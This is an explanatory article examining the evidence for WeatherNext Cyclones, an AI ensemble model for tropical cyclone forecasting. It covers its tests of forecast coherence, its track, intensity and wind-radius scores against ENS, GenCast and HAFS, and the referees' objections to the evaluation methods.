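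Alet and colleagues added no such score. They suggest their model produces coherent weather because only 32 random numbers control all the variation in a step. In the example of the two towns, the same random numbers affect both, so the network can more easily raise or lower the two winds together than vary them independently. With millions of values to predict, the easiest way to get all the probabilities right may be to learn how the values vary together. They describe this explanation as speculation and say it offers no guarantee.

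*STIPP* (2026), a study that corrected forecasts for weather stations in the French Alps, found that training with a separate score for each value produced artificial-looking results. Scoring several values together partly solved the problem. *STIPP* suggests that weather models may avoid this problem because they build a forecast step by step, with each state depending on the ones before.

In response to the referee, Alet and colleagues added three kinds of test to the paper. For the first, they divided the map into areas between 120 and 3,828 km across and scored the average or maximum value in each. A forecast with the right probabilities at every point but the wrong combinations of values across points would do badly on this test. According to the supplement, WeatherNext Cyclones beat GenCast in 100 per cent of comparisons using averages and 99 per cent of those using maximums.

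This doesn't measure coherence alone, since a model with better forecasts at individual points would also tend to have better area averages. But the preprint gives some reason to think that coherence did not suffer. The weather-only model's average advantage over GenCast there was 6.5 per cent at individual points, 8.7 per cent for area averages and 7.5 per cent for area maximums. If its weather had been less coherent than GenCast's, its advantage would probably have been smaller for areas than for individual points.

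Another test used quantities that depend on two predicted values. Wind speed combines the west–east and south–north winds, so a forecast must get the combination right. The authors also calculated the thickness of the layer of air between the 500 and 300 hectopascal levels, which depends on the layer's temperature and matters because tropical cyclones have warm cores. At short lead times, WeatherNext Cyclones beat GenCast by about 10 per cent on wind speed and 15 per cent on thickness, but the advantage shrank at longer lead times. Another referee said that testing the statistical relationships between variables directly would be more informative. The authors replied that they had chosen these quantities for their practical importance.

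The last test compared power spectra, which show how much a weather map varies at each spatial scale. Blurred forecasts have too little variation at small scales. The model's spectra generally matched those of the real analyses, but some variables had a small spike at the spacing of the network's internal mesh. In the preprint, the same kind of flaw appears as a faint honeycomb pattern in a 15-day forecast of humidity high in the atmosphere. The extra variation is tiny compared with the main weather patterns, but larger than GenCast's. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, forcing neighbouring points to vary together when they shouldn't.

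A conventional tracker follows storms in the model's weather fields about as accurately as the learned tracker does. This is further evidence that pressure and temperature vary together in the forecasts, since the conventional tracker could hardly do so well if they varied independently.

The referee was concerned about long forecasts. The authors found the model stable throughout its 15 days and left longer periods to future work. In the preprint, versions trained on only one step at a time broke down in roughly 0.1 per cent of forecasts by day 15, or about one member in an ensemble of 1,000. The researchers found no such cases after multi-step training.

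The tests show that the model's weather is coherent enough to compete with GenCast's, though they don't check every relationship the referee listed. They also don't explain why the method works. The authors called the result surprising and told the referee that a full investigation was beyond the paper's scope.

### Skill in forecasting the world's weather

The supplement compares the model's global weather forecasts with those of ENS and GenCast for 2023. Each comparison covers one variable at one height and one lead time of up to 15 days. WeatherNext Cyclones had a significantly better CRPS than ENS in 99.2 per cent of the comparisons, by 10.8 per cent on average and 27.6 per cent at most. It did better than GenCast in 99.8 per cent, by 7.3 per cent on average. Over the first ten days, these gains are equivalent to an average of about 26 extra hours of lead time over ENS and 19 over GenCast.

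The preprint tested whether the gain over GenCast came from the new method or just from a larger network. Alet and colleagues trained a smaller weather-only version with GenCast's network size and time step, then added the other improvements:

| Version of the weather-only model | Average CRPS improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| GenCast's size and 12-hour steps, one copy, single-step training | 2.7% |
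| the same, with multi-step training | 4.0% |
| full size, four copies, 6-hour steps, multi-step training | 6.5% |

The method therefore beats GenCast even without the larger network, but more than half of the final gain comes from the additions. The smallest version also matched or beat GenCast on most of the coherence tests. It was trained on only one step at a time, so multi-step training cannot be the main reason the model's forecasts are coherent.

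The comparison with ENS has a weakness at short lead times. The researchers scored every forecast against ECMWF's operational analysis, which is also the kind of data WeatherNext Cyclones trains on and starts from. Price and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that scoring against a single analysis favours ensembles with too little variety at the start. At a lead time of zero hours, an ensemble whose members all equalled the analysis would score perfectly, even if the analysis were wrong. ENS scores worse because it represents uncertainty in the analysis, which the test ignores. This matters less after several days, when the differences between forecasts have grown much larger than the errors in the analysis.

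The same weakness affects the evidence about the ensemble's spread. In a reliable ensemble, the members differ from their mean, on average, by about as much as the mean differs from what happens. In the preprint, the weather-only model came close to this at all lead times. This is good evidence that its forecasts vary by about the right amount several days ahead, but weaker evidence for the first day or so, when errors in the analysis make up more of the true uncertainty.

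The weather-only model's average advantage over ENS fell only modestly after the ENS grid was improved in June 2023, from 12.0 per cent to 9.7 per cent, although the two periods also cover different seasons.

Good global forecasting models can now be trained with less computation. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes an AI ensemble that beats the leading operational ensemble on nearly every variable and lead time after less than three days of training on older chips. The weather-only FGN model had a 6.3 per cent lower overall CRPS for 2022, but its training used more than 100 times as much computation.

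## The test on storms of 2023 and 2024: predicting where a storm goes

Large-scale winds steer a storm, so a model that forecasts the world's weather better than ENS should also forecast tracks better. To find out how much better, Alet and colleagues compared the track forecasts of WeatherNext Cyclones and the rival models with the best-track records for the same storms from 2023 and 2024.

### Which forecasts count

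To keep the test fair, the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each test year, using only data from earlier years. They explained in the *Peer Review File* that this matches how the model could be used in practice, with developers retraining it after each season. Only the data differed between the two training runs. The researchers pooled the scores from both years to get a larger sample.

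Retraining keeps the test storms out of the training data, but the model's designers probably knew how both seasons had gone while they were still developing it. They could have unintentionally made choices that suited those storms. There is no sign that this happened. The live forecasts of 2025 are a stricter check because Google DeepMind published them before anyone knew the outcome.

The scoring is a paired evaluation that follows the NHC's procedure. A forecast for a given time counts only if every model in the comparison predicts a storm at that time and the best track shows that a tropical or subtropical storm existed then. This excludes disturbances that have not yet become storms, and old storms that have left the tropics and draw energy from contrasts between warm and cold air.

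Because every model in a comparison must predict the storm, any comparison that includes HAFS covers only the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the two basins where the study uses HAFS forecasts. HAFS forecasts also stop after about five and a half days, and the study's charts continue without them. In one of these comparisons, the number of forecasts falls from 654 at one day to 188 at five days, because many storms don't last that long. It then rises to 291 at six days, presumably because storms from the other oceans can be included once HAFS has dropped out. The evidence that the model beats all its main rivals at once therefore comes from two basins, while the worldwide evidence comes from comparisons with the global models alone.

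An ensemble's track error is the distance between the average storm position forecast by its members and the observed centre. The average includes only members that still show the storm, and it is calculated only if they make up at least 30 per cent of the ensemble (15 of 50 members, for example).

Forecasts of the same storm are not independent. A ten-day storm can produce about 40 forecasts, one every six hours, and if a model misjudges the winds around it, many of those forecasts will go wrong together. Counting them as 40 separate pieces of evidence would make small differences between models look more certain than they are. Alet and colleagues therefore resampled whole storms. They drew storms at random from the test set, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the difference between two models. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the difference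 depended on which storms were in the sample.

### Early forecasts

The main scores use early forecasts, the kind that a forecaster would have had in time. Suppose it is 12:00 and the newest available run started at 06:00. That run predicted that the storm would now be at 25.0°N, 80.0°W, but the latest observations put it at 25.2°N, 80.3°W. The correction moves the predicted track 0.2 degrees north and 0.3 degrees west so that it starts from the right place. In outline:

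early position at lead time t = late position at (t + 6 hours) + (observed position now − late position at 6 hours)

A three-day early forecast therefore uses the position the original run predicted for 78 hours after it started. The observed position comes from the real-time reports, not the best track.

The first draft of the paper called this procedure "earlification". A referee found hardly any earlier use of the word, and the authors changed it to "interpolation", the usual term among forecasters. For HAFS, they used the NHC's own early forecasts.

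The correction starts every early forecast from the same observed position, so all the models look similar at short lead times. Their predicted tracks move apart as lead time increases.

The study assumes a six-hour delay for ENS, so it compares three-day forecasts using the ENS position at 78 hours. In practice, the delay is usually longer. Forecasters can use a run in real time only if it arrives within about six and a half hours of its nominal starting time. ENS misses that deadline, so they normally use an older run and take the three-day forecast from its position at 84 hours. A forecaster would therefore see a larger advantage over ENS than the published one.

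### Track errors

WeatherNext Cyclones had the lowest average track error in each of the study's comparisons. A table in the supplement compares it with five models that are not in the main comparison, using storms in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The regional models are HWRF, HMON and the second version of HAFS. The global models are HRES, which is the ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, and GEFS, the main US global ensemble.

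| Compared with | Forecasts scored at 1, 3 and 5 days | Most accurate of the rivals on track |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, GenCast, HAFS and a smaller version of the AI model | 654, 362, 188 | the smaller AI model, mostly |
| ENS, HRES, GEFS | 720, 390, 103 | ENS, from 3.5 days onwards |
| both versions of HAFS, HWRF, HMON | 718, 390, 216 | HAFS, especially version A |

Three days ahead, WeatherNext Cyclones had an average error of around 100 km, according to a chart from Google DeepMind. At the longer lead time where the average error of ENS reaches 300 km, the supplement reports an error about 100 km smaller for WeatherNext Cyclones, a reduction of about a third.

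HAFS predicts tracks less accurately than the global ensembles. This puzzled one referee, because HAFS covers both the surrounding winds and the storm's core. After talking to NHC forecasters, the authors gave three reasons. HAFS can lose part of the large-scale flow that steers the storm when its coarse and fine grids exchange information. Its developers tuned some settings for intensity and not for track. It also makes only one forecast, so there is no ensemble to average.

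Another referee thought it unfair to compare the average of the AI ensemble with single physics-based forecasts, and suggested scoring individual members as well. The authors replied that the supplement shows both kinds of comparison, but the published version contains only their argument for using the ensemble mean.

Averaging is unlikely to explain all of WeatherNext Cyclones' advantage on tracks. The mean of ENS has a lower track error than HRES only from 3.5 days onwards, so averaging seems to bring the ECMWF little or no benefit before then, but WeatherNext Cyclones beats HRES at those shorter lead times too. Averaging may explain part of its lead over HAFS and HRES at four or five days. It can't explain the lead over ENS or GenCast, which are also ensembles of 50.

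An average position can also be misleading. If half the members take a storm into Florida and the other half take it out to sea, the average lies somewhere in between, where no member puts the storm. Alet and colleagues therefore also scored the full set of predicted positions with the energy score, which extends the CRPS from single numbers to positions:

energy score = average distance from the members to the observed centre − half the average distance between pairs of members

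Like the CRPS, this score is strictly proper, and lower values are better. The smaller version of the model mostly beat the earlier systems on the paired tests of probabilities, which include this score, and the full model did better still.

The model's advantage is less clear in how well the spread of its predicted tracks matches their errors. The first draft described this match as similar to that of ENS, then implied that it was better, and the authors reworded the passage when a referee noticed the inconsistency. However, the supplement reports that the model's track probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS or GenCast in a separate test that also covers storms that had not yet formed.

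### Differences between oceans and between storms

One referee worried that the model might apply patterns learned in the North Atlantic, where the storm records are best, to oceans with poorer data. In reply, the authors pointed to maps of where each model did better, averaged over all lead times. The improvement in track over ENS is mostly uniform across the world's oceans and doesn't clearly depend on how close a storm is to land. The AI forecast was much worse only in rare cases.

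These maps suggest that the forecasts have no large regional failures. But they don't give the average error for each basin, so they can't show whether the gain in the northern Indian Ocean, for example, is a full day or half a day. They also include disturbances and extratropical storms, which the main scores leave out.

A referee thought from the maps that the model beat ENS and HAFS by the most when a storm was changing direction, for example when it stopped moving west and curved towards the pole. If that is right, the gain comes where forecasters need it most, because a forecast that mistimes a turn can put the storm on the wrong stretch of coast. The authors made new calculations to answer another question in the same comment, but they didn't test this observation.

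### Storms that a model fails to predict

The most serious objection to the paired evaluation came from a referee in the second round of review. The referee argued that counting only the storms that every model predicts strongly favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but forecast the rest very well. The referee asked for each system's hit rate, the share of real storms that it predicted.

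Suppose two models are tested on ten storms. One loses track of the three that are hardest for it to forecast, but forecasts the other seven well. The second tracks all ten. The paired test scores both models only on the seven storms that both tracked. This leaves out the three that the first model lost, so it isn't penalized for losing them and the second model gets no credit for tracking them.

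The authors accepted that the paired scores could in principle favour overly cautious systems, but they didn't add hit rates. They mainly pointed to the paper's unpaired tests, which include every storm in the archive, whether or not the other models predicted it. These tests use relative economic value, a measure of how much a forecast helps someone who must decide whether to pay for protection. A value of 0 means the forecast is no more useful than knowing how often storms usually strike, and 1 means it is as useful as a perfect forecast. A model that misses many storms leaves its users unprotected, so its value falls. On track forecasts, WeatherNext Cyclones scores higher than ENS and GenCast.

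The economic value result is good evidence that the model's track results don't come from skipping difficult storms. A hit rate would be more informative, because economic value combines missed storms, false alarms and position errors in one number. A model could miss slightly more storms than ENS and still have a higher economic value if it placed the others more accurately.

The authors also argued that hit rates could be unfair to regional models. An agency may not run HAFS for every storm because its computing is limited, and each absent forecast would count as a miss. This is a fair point about HAFS but not about ENS or GenCast, which cover the whole globe. The authors could have answered the referee directly by giving hit rates for the three global ensembles.

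Such figures are not unusual. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* gives a detection rate next to the track error at each lead time. For the north-east Pacific, the rate was 97 per cent at one to three days and 90 per cent at five days, where the average position error was 326 km. The detection rate shows how many storms the average error leaves out.

### What "a day gained" means

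The claim of an extra day comes from comparing lead times at which two models are equally accurate. For each model, take the lead time at which its average track error reaches a chosen distance e. The gain is the difference between them:

gain(e) = lead time at which WeatherNext Cyclones reaches error e − lead time at which ENS reaches error e

Alet and colleagues find a 27-hour gain in lead time at a track error of 300 km. Google DeepMind similarly says the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

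The gain in hours and the reduction in kilometres both measure the gap between the error curves of ENS and WeatherNext Cyclones. When the ENS error reaches 300 km, the WeatherNext Cyclones error is about 200 km and takes another 27 hours to reach 300 km, growing by almost 4 km an hour. If errors grew twice as fast, the same 100 km gap would correspond to only about half as many hours.

The number of hours gained therefore depends on the error chosen. *Cette IA prévoit la trajectoire des cyclones bien plus rapidement* (Adrien, 2026) reports a gain of more than 30 hours at some levels of accuracy, which is compatible with 27 hours at 300 km. Google DeepMind says the model gains more than 24 hours on average, but that figure covers intensity and wind structure as well as track.

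The 27-hour gain comes from comparing late forecasts, which are not shifted to the storm's latest position, and it doesn't account for delivery times, so it reflects only the difference between the models themselves. In practice, ENS reaches forecasters about six hours later than the AI model, so the gain in daily use could be up to six hours larger.

The paired design scores both models on the same storms at any one lead time, but the storms change from one lead time to the next. Only long-lived storms can contribute to the scores at five days, for example. Comparing a three-day error with a four-day error therefore involves somewhat different groups of storms. This probably matters little over a single day, but it is another reason to treat 27 hours as approximate.

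GenCast, an earlier model, already predicted tracks better than ENS, with a lead of 6 to 12 hours in Google's *WeatherNext evaluations*. Subtracting that lead from the 27-hour gain over ENS leaves a gain over GenCast of about 15 to 21 hours. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tests, but it fits the results for global weather, where the average gain was 26 hours over ENS and 19 over GenCast. The close match suggests that most of the improvement in tracks comes from better forecasts of the steering winds, and that the storm maps add little. The researchers' comparison of trackers also supports this.

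The gain of "about a day" in track forecasts is over the leading physics-based ensemble. The gain over Google DeepMind's previous model was probably somewhat smaller.

The evidence from paired tracks also ends well before the model's forecasts do. A referee asked why the abstract mentioned 15 days when the text showed little beyond five, and the authors replied that too few cyclones last longer than a week. Their unpaired tests reach ten days, which is as far as the ENS cyclone tracks go.

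### A decade of progress

To put the gain in perspective, Alet and colleagues measured how quickly ENS had improved. They compared its average worldwide track error in 2005–2014 with that in 2015–2024, using ten-year periods to even out easy and difficult seasons.

| Change at an error of 300 km | Lead time gained | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, from 2005–2014 to 2015–2024 | about 22 hours | 65 km |
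| from ENS to WeatherNext Cyclones, 2023–2024 | 27 hours | 100 km |

At ENS's past rate of improvement, 27 hours corresponds to about 12 years of progress and 100 km to about 15, so the claim of a decade slightly understates the gain on this measure. The claim also agrees with a rule of thumb that the supplement cites from earlier research, that forecasts of large-scale weather and official track forecasts in the Atlantic and the western North Pacific have gained roughly one day of lead time per decade. "A day" and "a decade" therefore describe the same gain, first in lead time and then in years of past progress.

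One row of the table compares the AI model with ENS on the same storms, while the other compares ENS across two decades with different storms. Some of the 22 hours could therefore reflect storms that were easier or harder to predict, although averaging over ten years reduces that risk. The AI model's figure, however, comes from only two seasons.

The 27 hours that WeatherNext Cyclones gains over ENS are in addition to ENS's own improvement. They do not mean that the AI model could have replaced ten years of work on physics-based forecasting. ENS improved because of faster computers, better observations and better methods of combining them into an analysis. WeatherNext Cyclones trains on those analyses and starts each forecast from one, so it benefits from the same work, as its developers acknowledge.

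### Better accuracy and earlier warnings

Many accounts of the study describe the gain as extra warning time. Lapointe (2026) does so in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*. Nature's Japanese summary of its September cover story, *熱帯低気圧をAIで予報する*, also refers to warnings with a day more notice than those from other models. Google DeepMind writes that the forecasts "can give an extra day of warning" and later on the same page, more precisely, that they provide an extra day's worth of predictive accuracy.

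The track test measured the distance between predicted and observed storm centres. It didn't examine any warnings, or whether an agency could have issued them sooner.

The 27-hour gain is an average and varied from storm to storm. ENS was already accurate for some storms, and for a few it was better than the AI model. Forecasters can't know in advance which kind of storm is approaching, so they benefit over many storms from using the model that is better on average.

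The comparison with ENS also overstates how much official forecasts would improve. Forecasters already combine several models, and their official forecasts have usually been more accurate than any single model. If those forecasts were already better than ENS, adding a model that is a day ahead of ENS would improve them by less than a day.

Besides the track, an agency deciding whether to warn has to consider how strong the storm will be, how far its winds will reach, how long an evacuation takes and how much harm a false alarm would do. Adrien makes a more limited claim than the headlines, namely that information about a storm's likely path can become reliable enough more than a day earlier. That could give emergency services more time to prepare, if they trust the forecast and are ready to act on it.

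## Predicting how strong and how large a storm becomes

Better forecasts of the large-scale winds explain most of the improvement in track forecasts. The improvement in intensity forecasts is harder to explain, because a storm's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre that a 28 km grid barely resolves. Earlier AI models on similar grids had predicted intensity poorly. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) still reported that no global AI model matched even a coarse physics-based model on average intensity error.

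### Why winds on a coarse grid are too weak

Meteorologists often describe a storm's winds with a simple formula called a Rankine vortex. The wind rises steadily from zero at the centre to a peak Vₘ at a distance rₘ, then falls away:

V = Vₘ × (r / rₘ) inside rₘ

V = Vₘ × (rₘ / r)ˣ outside rₘ

Suppose the peak is 100 knots at 20 km from the centre, and x is 0.5. If the centre lies exactly on a grid point, the nearest other points are 28 km away, where the wind has dropped to about 85 knots. The highest wind on the grid is then 15 knots too low, even if every value is exact. The error is larger in real data, because each value is an average over its surroundings and the model behind the data can't form such a tight ring of strong wind.

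*Resolving tropical cyclone intensity in models* estimates the effect from records of Atlantic storms. Even under optimistic assumptions, a model with a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree or more should not produce a realistic number of Category 4 and 5 hurricanes (winds of at least 113 knots). If it does, its wind field is probably wrong in some other way.

The coarse grid is only one cause. DeMaria and colleagues studied the 2023 storms and found that the ECMWF's main physics-based model started with storms about 20 knots too weak. The AI models' bias exceeded that within 12 hours, and their average error levelled off at about 40 knots after three days.

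They suspected the training score was also a cause. A model that minimises squared error is penalised twice for putting a strong, compact storm slightly in the wrong place, once for the winds it predicted where there were none and again for the winds it missed. It can reduce the penalty by predicting a weaker, broader storm.

To test this idea, DeMaria and colleagues took a Rankine vortex with a peak wind of 53 knots at 40 km and moved it 15 km, a typical track error for a six-hour step. They then found the vortex at the original position that matched the displaced one with the least squared error, and repeated the process 28 times to imitate a week's forecast. The vortex weakened and spread out, and its peak wind ended up close to the peak wind in the AI forecasts. It weakened more slowly at first than the storms in those forecasts, which suggests that the weak winds in the training data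 account for much of the early drop.

WeatherNext Cyclones avoids both problems because its storm maps learn from recorded peak winds and keep a storm's strength separate from its position.

### A stronger version of GenCast

Beating GenCast's raw winds would have proved little, which is why Alet and colleagues estimated them from the pressure at the storm's centre instead. They started from a relationship that Atkinson and Holliday published in 1977 for storms in the western North Pacific:

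peak wind in knots = 6.7 × (1010 − central pressure in millibars)^0.644

The formula converts a central pressure of 950 millibars to a wind speed of about 94 knots. The fall in pressure covers a wider area than the ring of strongest winds, so a coarse grid represents it better. The fall is still too small on the grid, so the researchers adjusted the formula's constants to compensate.

One referee questioned whether Alet and colleagues should modify a rival model at all, and asked to see the results with and without the change. The supplement now shows both, and the correction clearly reduces GenCast's average error and bias. Another referee suggested a newer formula, from 2017. Alet and colleagues replied that they didn't have time to refit it and didn't expect it to make GenCast or ENS better than HAFS. That expectation is probably right, but GenCast may have been a slightly weaker baseline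 without the newer formula.

The supplement describes no such pressure correction for ENS. ENS does benefit from the adjustment that turns a late forecast into an early one. If a model's six-hour forecast puts a storm's winds at 80 knots and the latest observations put them at 100, the NHC's procedure can add the missing 20 knots to the later forecast winds as well. DeMaria and colleagues found that this greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the 2023 AI models' bias toward winds that were too weak. HAFS, which has a fine grid designed for this task, is therefore a much harder test of intensity forecasts than ENS or GenCast.

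### Intensity errors in 2023 and 2024

In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, WeatherNext Cyclones had lower average intensity errors than every physics-based model in the supplement at almost all lead times. Among the global models, ENS did about as well as the ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast and better than the US ensemble. Both versions of HAFS and the older HMON had similar errors. A chart in Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) shows an average error of around 11 knots for the AI model three days ahead, and the company's charts show an advantage of roughly a day over the other models.

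Alet and colleagues compared the gain with the past progress of HWRF, the US regional model with the longest continuous record. The NHC's official intensity forecasts for the Atlantic hardly improved between 1970 and 2010. Around 2010, the US Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project began investing heavily in HWRF, and official forecasts improved over the following decade. Between 2009–2014 and 2019–2024, the lead time at which HWRF's average error reached 15 knots increased by about 31 hours.

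For the storms of 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones predicted intensity 40 hours further ahead than HWRF with the same error. At the lead time where HWRF's average error reached 15 knots, WeatherNext Cyclones' average error was 4 knots smaller. At HWRF's past rate of improvement, a 40-hour gain would take about 13 years.

The AI model cut the intensity error by about 27 per cent, compared with about a third for tracks. The gain in hours is nevertheless larger than the 27 hours for tracks, because intensity errors grow slowly with lead time. The AI model's error takes 40 hours to rise from 11 to 15 knots, or about a tenth of a knot per hour, so a modest reduction in error translates into many hours.

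The US weather service began replacing HWRF with HAFS in 2023, but the researchers used HWRF because it had a long record. The 40-hour lead is therefore over an older model, and it applies to late forecasts that were not adjusted to the storm's current strength.

The AI model's lead over HAFS is less consistent than its lead over ENS. Alet and colleagues mapped the differences in intensity error, as they had for tracks, and found that the model did better than ENS almost everywhere. They describe the comparison with HAFS as "more nuanced", with more cases in which HAFS had the smaller error. These cases don't cluster in either ocean or near land, so forecasters can't draw a simple rule from the maps for when to prefer HAFS.

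The storm's strength doesn't seem to provide such a rule either. In reply to a referee, Alet and colleagues calculated several correlations that they left out of the paper:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AI model's track error and its intensity error | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| AI model's intensity error and the storm's actual strength | about 0.38 to 0.50 |
| AI model's advantage over HAFS and the storm's actual strength | about 0, at one, three and five days |

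The first row means that a forecast can predict the track poorly and the intensity well, or the reverse. The second is expected, since a forecast has more room to be wrong about a very strong storm. The authors conclude from the third row that the model's advantage over HAFS is uniform across weak and strong storms, which goes a little too far. A correlation near zero rules out a steady trend, but HAFS could still do better within a narrow range of strengths, and most forecasts in the sample are for storms well below the highest categories. The result does show that the model's lead doesn't come mainly from weak storms.

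### An average against a single forecast

The objection that an ensemble mean has an unfair advantage over a single forecast applies especially to intensity, where the main comparison models (HAFS, HWRF and HMON) each produce only one forecast.

The advantage of averaging can be large. Suppose that an ensemble is reliable, so that the real storm behaves like one more member. The members then differ from the mean by about as much as the real storm does. A single member differs from the real storm by more, because both have strayed from the mean, independently of each other. If the typical distance from the mean is σ, the two typical errors are:

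error of the ensemble mean ≈ σ

error of a single member ≈ √2 × σ

A single member's error is thus about 40 per cent larger than the ensemble mean's. When HWRF's average error is 15 knots, the AI model's ensemble mean is off by 11, so a single member would be off by a little over 15. On this rough estimate, a single AI forecast would be no better than a single HWRF forecast, and averaging would account for the AI model's whole advantage. This assumes that the ensemble's spread is accurate, and only scores for individual members could confirm the estimate.

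Alet and colleagues argue in their defence that forecasters use ensemble means in the same way, and point out that the NHC evaluates such means alongside single forecasts in its annual reports. They also cite their CRPS tests of the full range of forecasts. Those tests help with the comparison to ENS and GenCast, which are also ensembles, but not with the comparison to HAFS.

The defence is a good one for forecasters. HAFS takes too much computing power to run as a large ensemble, so the practical choice is between one HAFS forecast and an average of many AI forecasts. The objection matters more to anyone who wants to know why the AI model does better, because its lead over the regional models may come more from averaging 50 runs, which is possible because each run takes little computing power, than from better modelling of individual storms.

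The ENS mean predicts intensity only about as well as the ECMWF's single forecast, probably because averaging can't correct an error that all the members share, such as winds that are too low. The AI model needed both realistic winds and many forecasts to predict intensity well.

A comparison with the statistical intensity models would have helped to separate these effects, because those models also predict a kind of average outcome instead of simulating one possible storm. The supplement doesn't include them among the individual models it compares with WeatherNext Cyclones.

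### How far the winds reach

In the early manuscript, the authors wrote that the model predicts a storm's "structure". A referee objected that structure also includes a storm's vertical arrangement, and the authors changed the word in the abstract to "size", which they measure by the wind radii.

Scoring these distances is awkward because many are missing from the storm records. Some forecasters leave an entry blank to mean zero, but other blanks mean that nobody recorded a value. The paper's first draft skipped every blank. For the revision, Alet and colleagues filled in a zero wherever the storm's peak wind showed that the distance must be zero. A storm with a peak of 54 knots, for example, has no 64-knot winds in any direction. About 1 to 2 per cent of the distances were still missing, and the researchers excluded those from the paired scores.

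They could then reasonably score the forecasts in two ways. Conditional scoring, which the NHC uses, counts a case only when the real storm and all the models' storms exceed a given wind speed. Ensemble members with weaker storms are left out of the average. This measures how well a model predicts the size of the wind field, given that such winds exist. Unconditional scoring counts every case, including those where the wind field has zero size, so it also tests whether a model correctly predicts when the winds won't occur.

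Suppose a storm peaks at 60 knots, but a model predicts 70 knots and a 64-knot radius of 20 km. Unconditional scoring counts this as an error of 20 km. Conditional scoring excludes the case because the mistake was about strength. But unconditional scoring also counts an error of zero for every weak storm that the model correctly gives a radius of zero, which can make the average error for 64-knot winds look very small.

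The choice also changes the amount of evidence, as the numbers of forecasts in the comparison with ENS and HAFS show:

| Wind speed | Conditional scoring: 1, 3 and 5 days | Unconditional scoring: 1, 3 and 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 34 knots | 695, 386, 201 | 743, 406, 226 |
| 50 knots | 410, 238, 110 | 743, 406, 226 |
| 64 knots | 247, 127, 65 | 743, 406, 226 |

The authors showed the referees results with both conditional and unconditional scoring for all three wind speeds. WeatherNext Cyclones beat ENS and HAFS almost throughout, and the only exception mentioned in the letter is at a lead time of one day. The authors said they chose conditional scoring and decided to feature the 34-knot winds before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that they picked the most flattering version. However, the supplement's comparisons with other models have the same number of cases at all three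 wind speeds, which fits unconditional scoring.

In those comparisons, the AI model had the lowest errors at every lead time and every wind speed. The two versions of HAFS performed about equally well, consistently beating HMON and also beating HWRF on 64-knot winds at the longer lead times. The global models had similar errors to one another. GenCast isn't included because it doesn't predict wind radii.

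The result for size is more consistent than the result for intensity, but the records behind it are less certain. The recorded wind radii are estimates, and when a referee asked the authors to describe the uncertainty in them, they cited the archive's documentation. A forecast error of a few kilometres may be smaller than the error in the record, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one model's error.

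The model also predicts the radius of maximum wind, the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds, but the paper gives no scores for it. A referee asked for some because this distance helps determine the storm surge and the area that the worst winds hit at landfall. Alet and colleagues left them out because the archive holds far fewer values for this radius than for the others, they doubted the accuracy of the values it does hold, and the official early version of HAFS doesn't include this radius.

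They did show the referees a comparison using late HAFS forecasts that they had adjusted themselves, and the AI model beat HAFS and ENS at every lead time. The referee had pointed out that the NHC began checking this quantity after each Atlantic season only in 2021, so most of the model's training data are questionable, but the Atlantic values for 2023 and 2024 are probably more reliable. A test on only those Atlantic storms might have been small, but it would have avoided the least reliable data.

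### How coarse the grid really is

Google DeepMind describes the model's 28 km data as "100x coarser than traditional models". Whether that is right depends on the model and on what one counts:

| Grid used for comparison | 28 km is coarser by length | 28 km is coarser by area |
|---|---|---|
| HAFS near the storm, 2 km | 14 times | 196 times |
| HAFS elsewhere, 6 km | about 5 times | about 22 times |
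| ENS, 9 km | about 3 times | about 10 times |

The figure of 100 doesn't exactly match any of these grids. It would be correct for a 2.8 km grid if grid cells are compared by area, so it is a reasonable round number for regional hurricane models. It is far too high for ENS, and too high for all of the grids if cells are compared by length.

The AI model receives its data on a 28 km grid, but the ECMWF produces these operational analyses with a model whose grid is about 9 km. Some effects of smaller-scale processes may therefore remain in the coarser values, for example in the pressure and temperature around a storm. Although the network doesn't need a fine grid itself, nobody has shown that it would work without data prepared on one.

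The puzzle is greater for WeatherNext Cyclones Mini, a smaller version of the model, because a storm's entire core fits inside one of its grid cells. Its grid has a spacing of one degree, about 111 km at the equator, and one-sixteenth as many points as the full model's. Its developers built Mini for people with limited computing power. It uses a single trained network with 16 layers, while the full model uses four networks with 24 layers each.

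The Mini model is less accurate than the full one, but Alet and colleagues found that it mostly beat ENS, HAFS and GenCast on the measures available for each, including intensity and the reach of 34-knot winds. Its forecasts varied too much at short lead times, which the researchers attribute to the greater uncertainty that comes with coarser inputs.

The coarser version's success is strong evidence that good average intensity forecasts don't require a fine grid. We can't tell from it how much the full model gains from its 28 km grid, because the two versions also differ in the size and number of their networks.

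### Inferring a storm's strength from its surroundings

HAFS calculates a storm's peak wind by simulating how air, heat and moisture move through its core. WeatherNext Cyclones estimates the peak wind from patterns that accompanied strong or weak storms in the past. If two storms looked identical on the 28 km grid but had different cores, WeatherNext Cyclones would give them the same range of forecasts. HAFS could in principle produce different forecasts for them if its starting data captured the difference.

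There are good physical reasons why a storm's surroundings should be so useful for predicting its strength. The heat available from the ocean and the temperature of the air at different heights set a theoretical limit on that strength (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026, *TCBench*). Other conditions keep most storms below the limit. Dry air can enter a storm when the wind changes strongly with height, and a storm can weaken itself by stirring up cold water from below. Many of these conditions extend over hundreds of kilometres. The network receives sea surface temperature, along with air temperature, humidity and wind at 13 heights, so it has most of what it needs to estimate them, but it has no data on the water below the surface.

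Forecasters have long used statistical intensity models that rely on the same relationships. Gomez and colleagues note that these models remain useful, particularly at longer lead times.

Other AI research also supports the explanation that coarse forecasts already contain the information needed to predict storm intensity. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) describes small networks that convert the output of coarse AI weather models into well-calibrated probabilities of storm intensity. Networks designed to recognise spatial patterns had no clear advantage over simpler ones. The ECMWF's later add-on worked in a similar way and matched Google DeepMind's model on average wind error.

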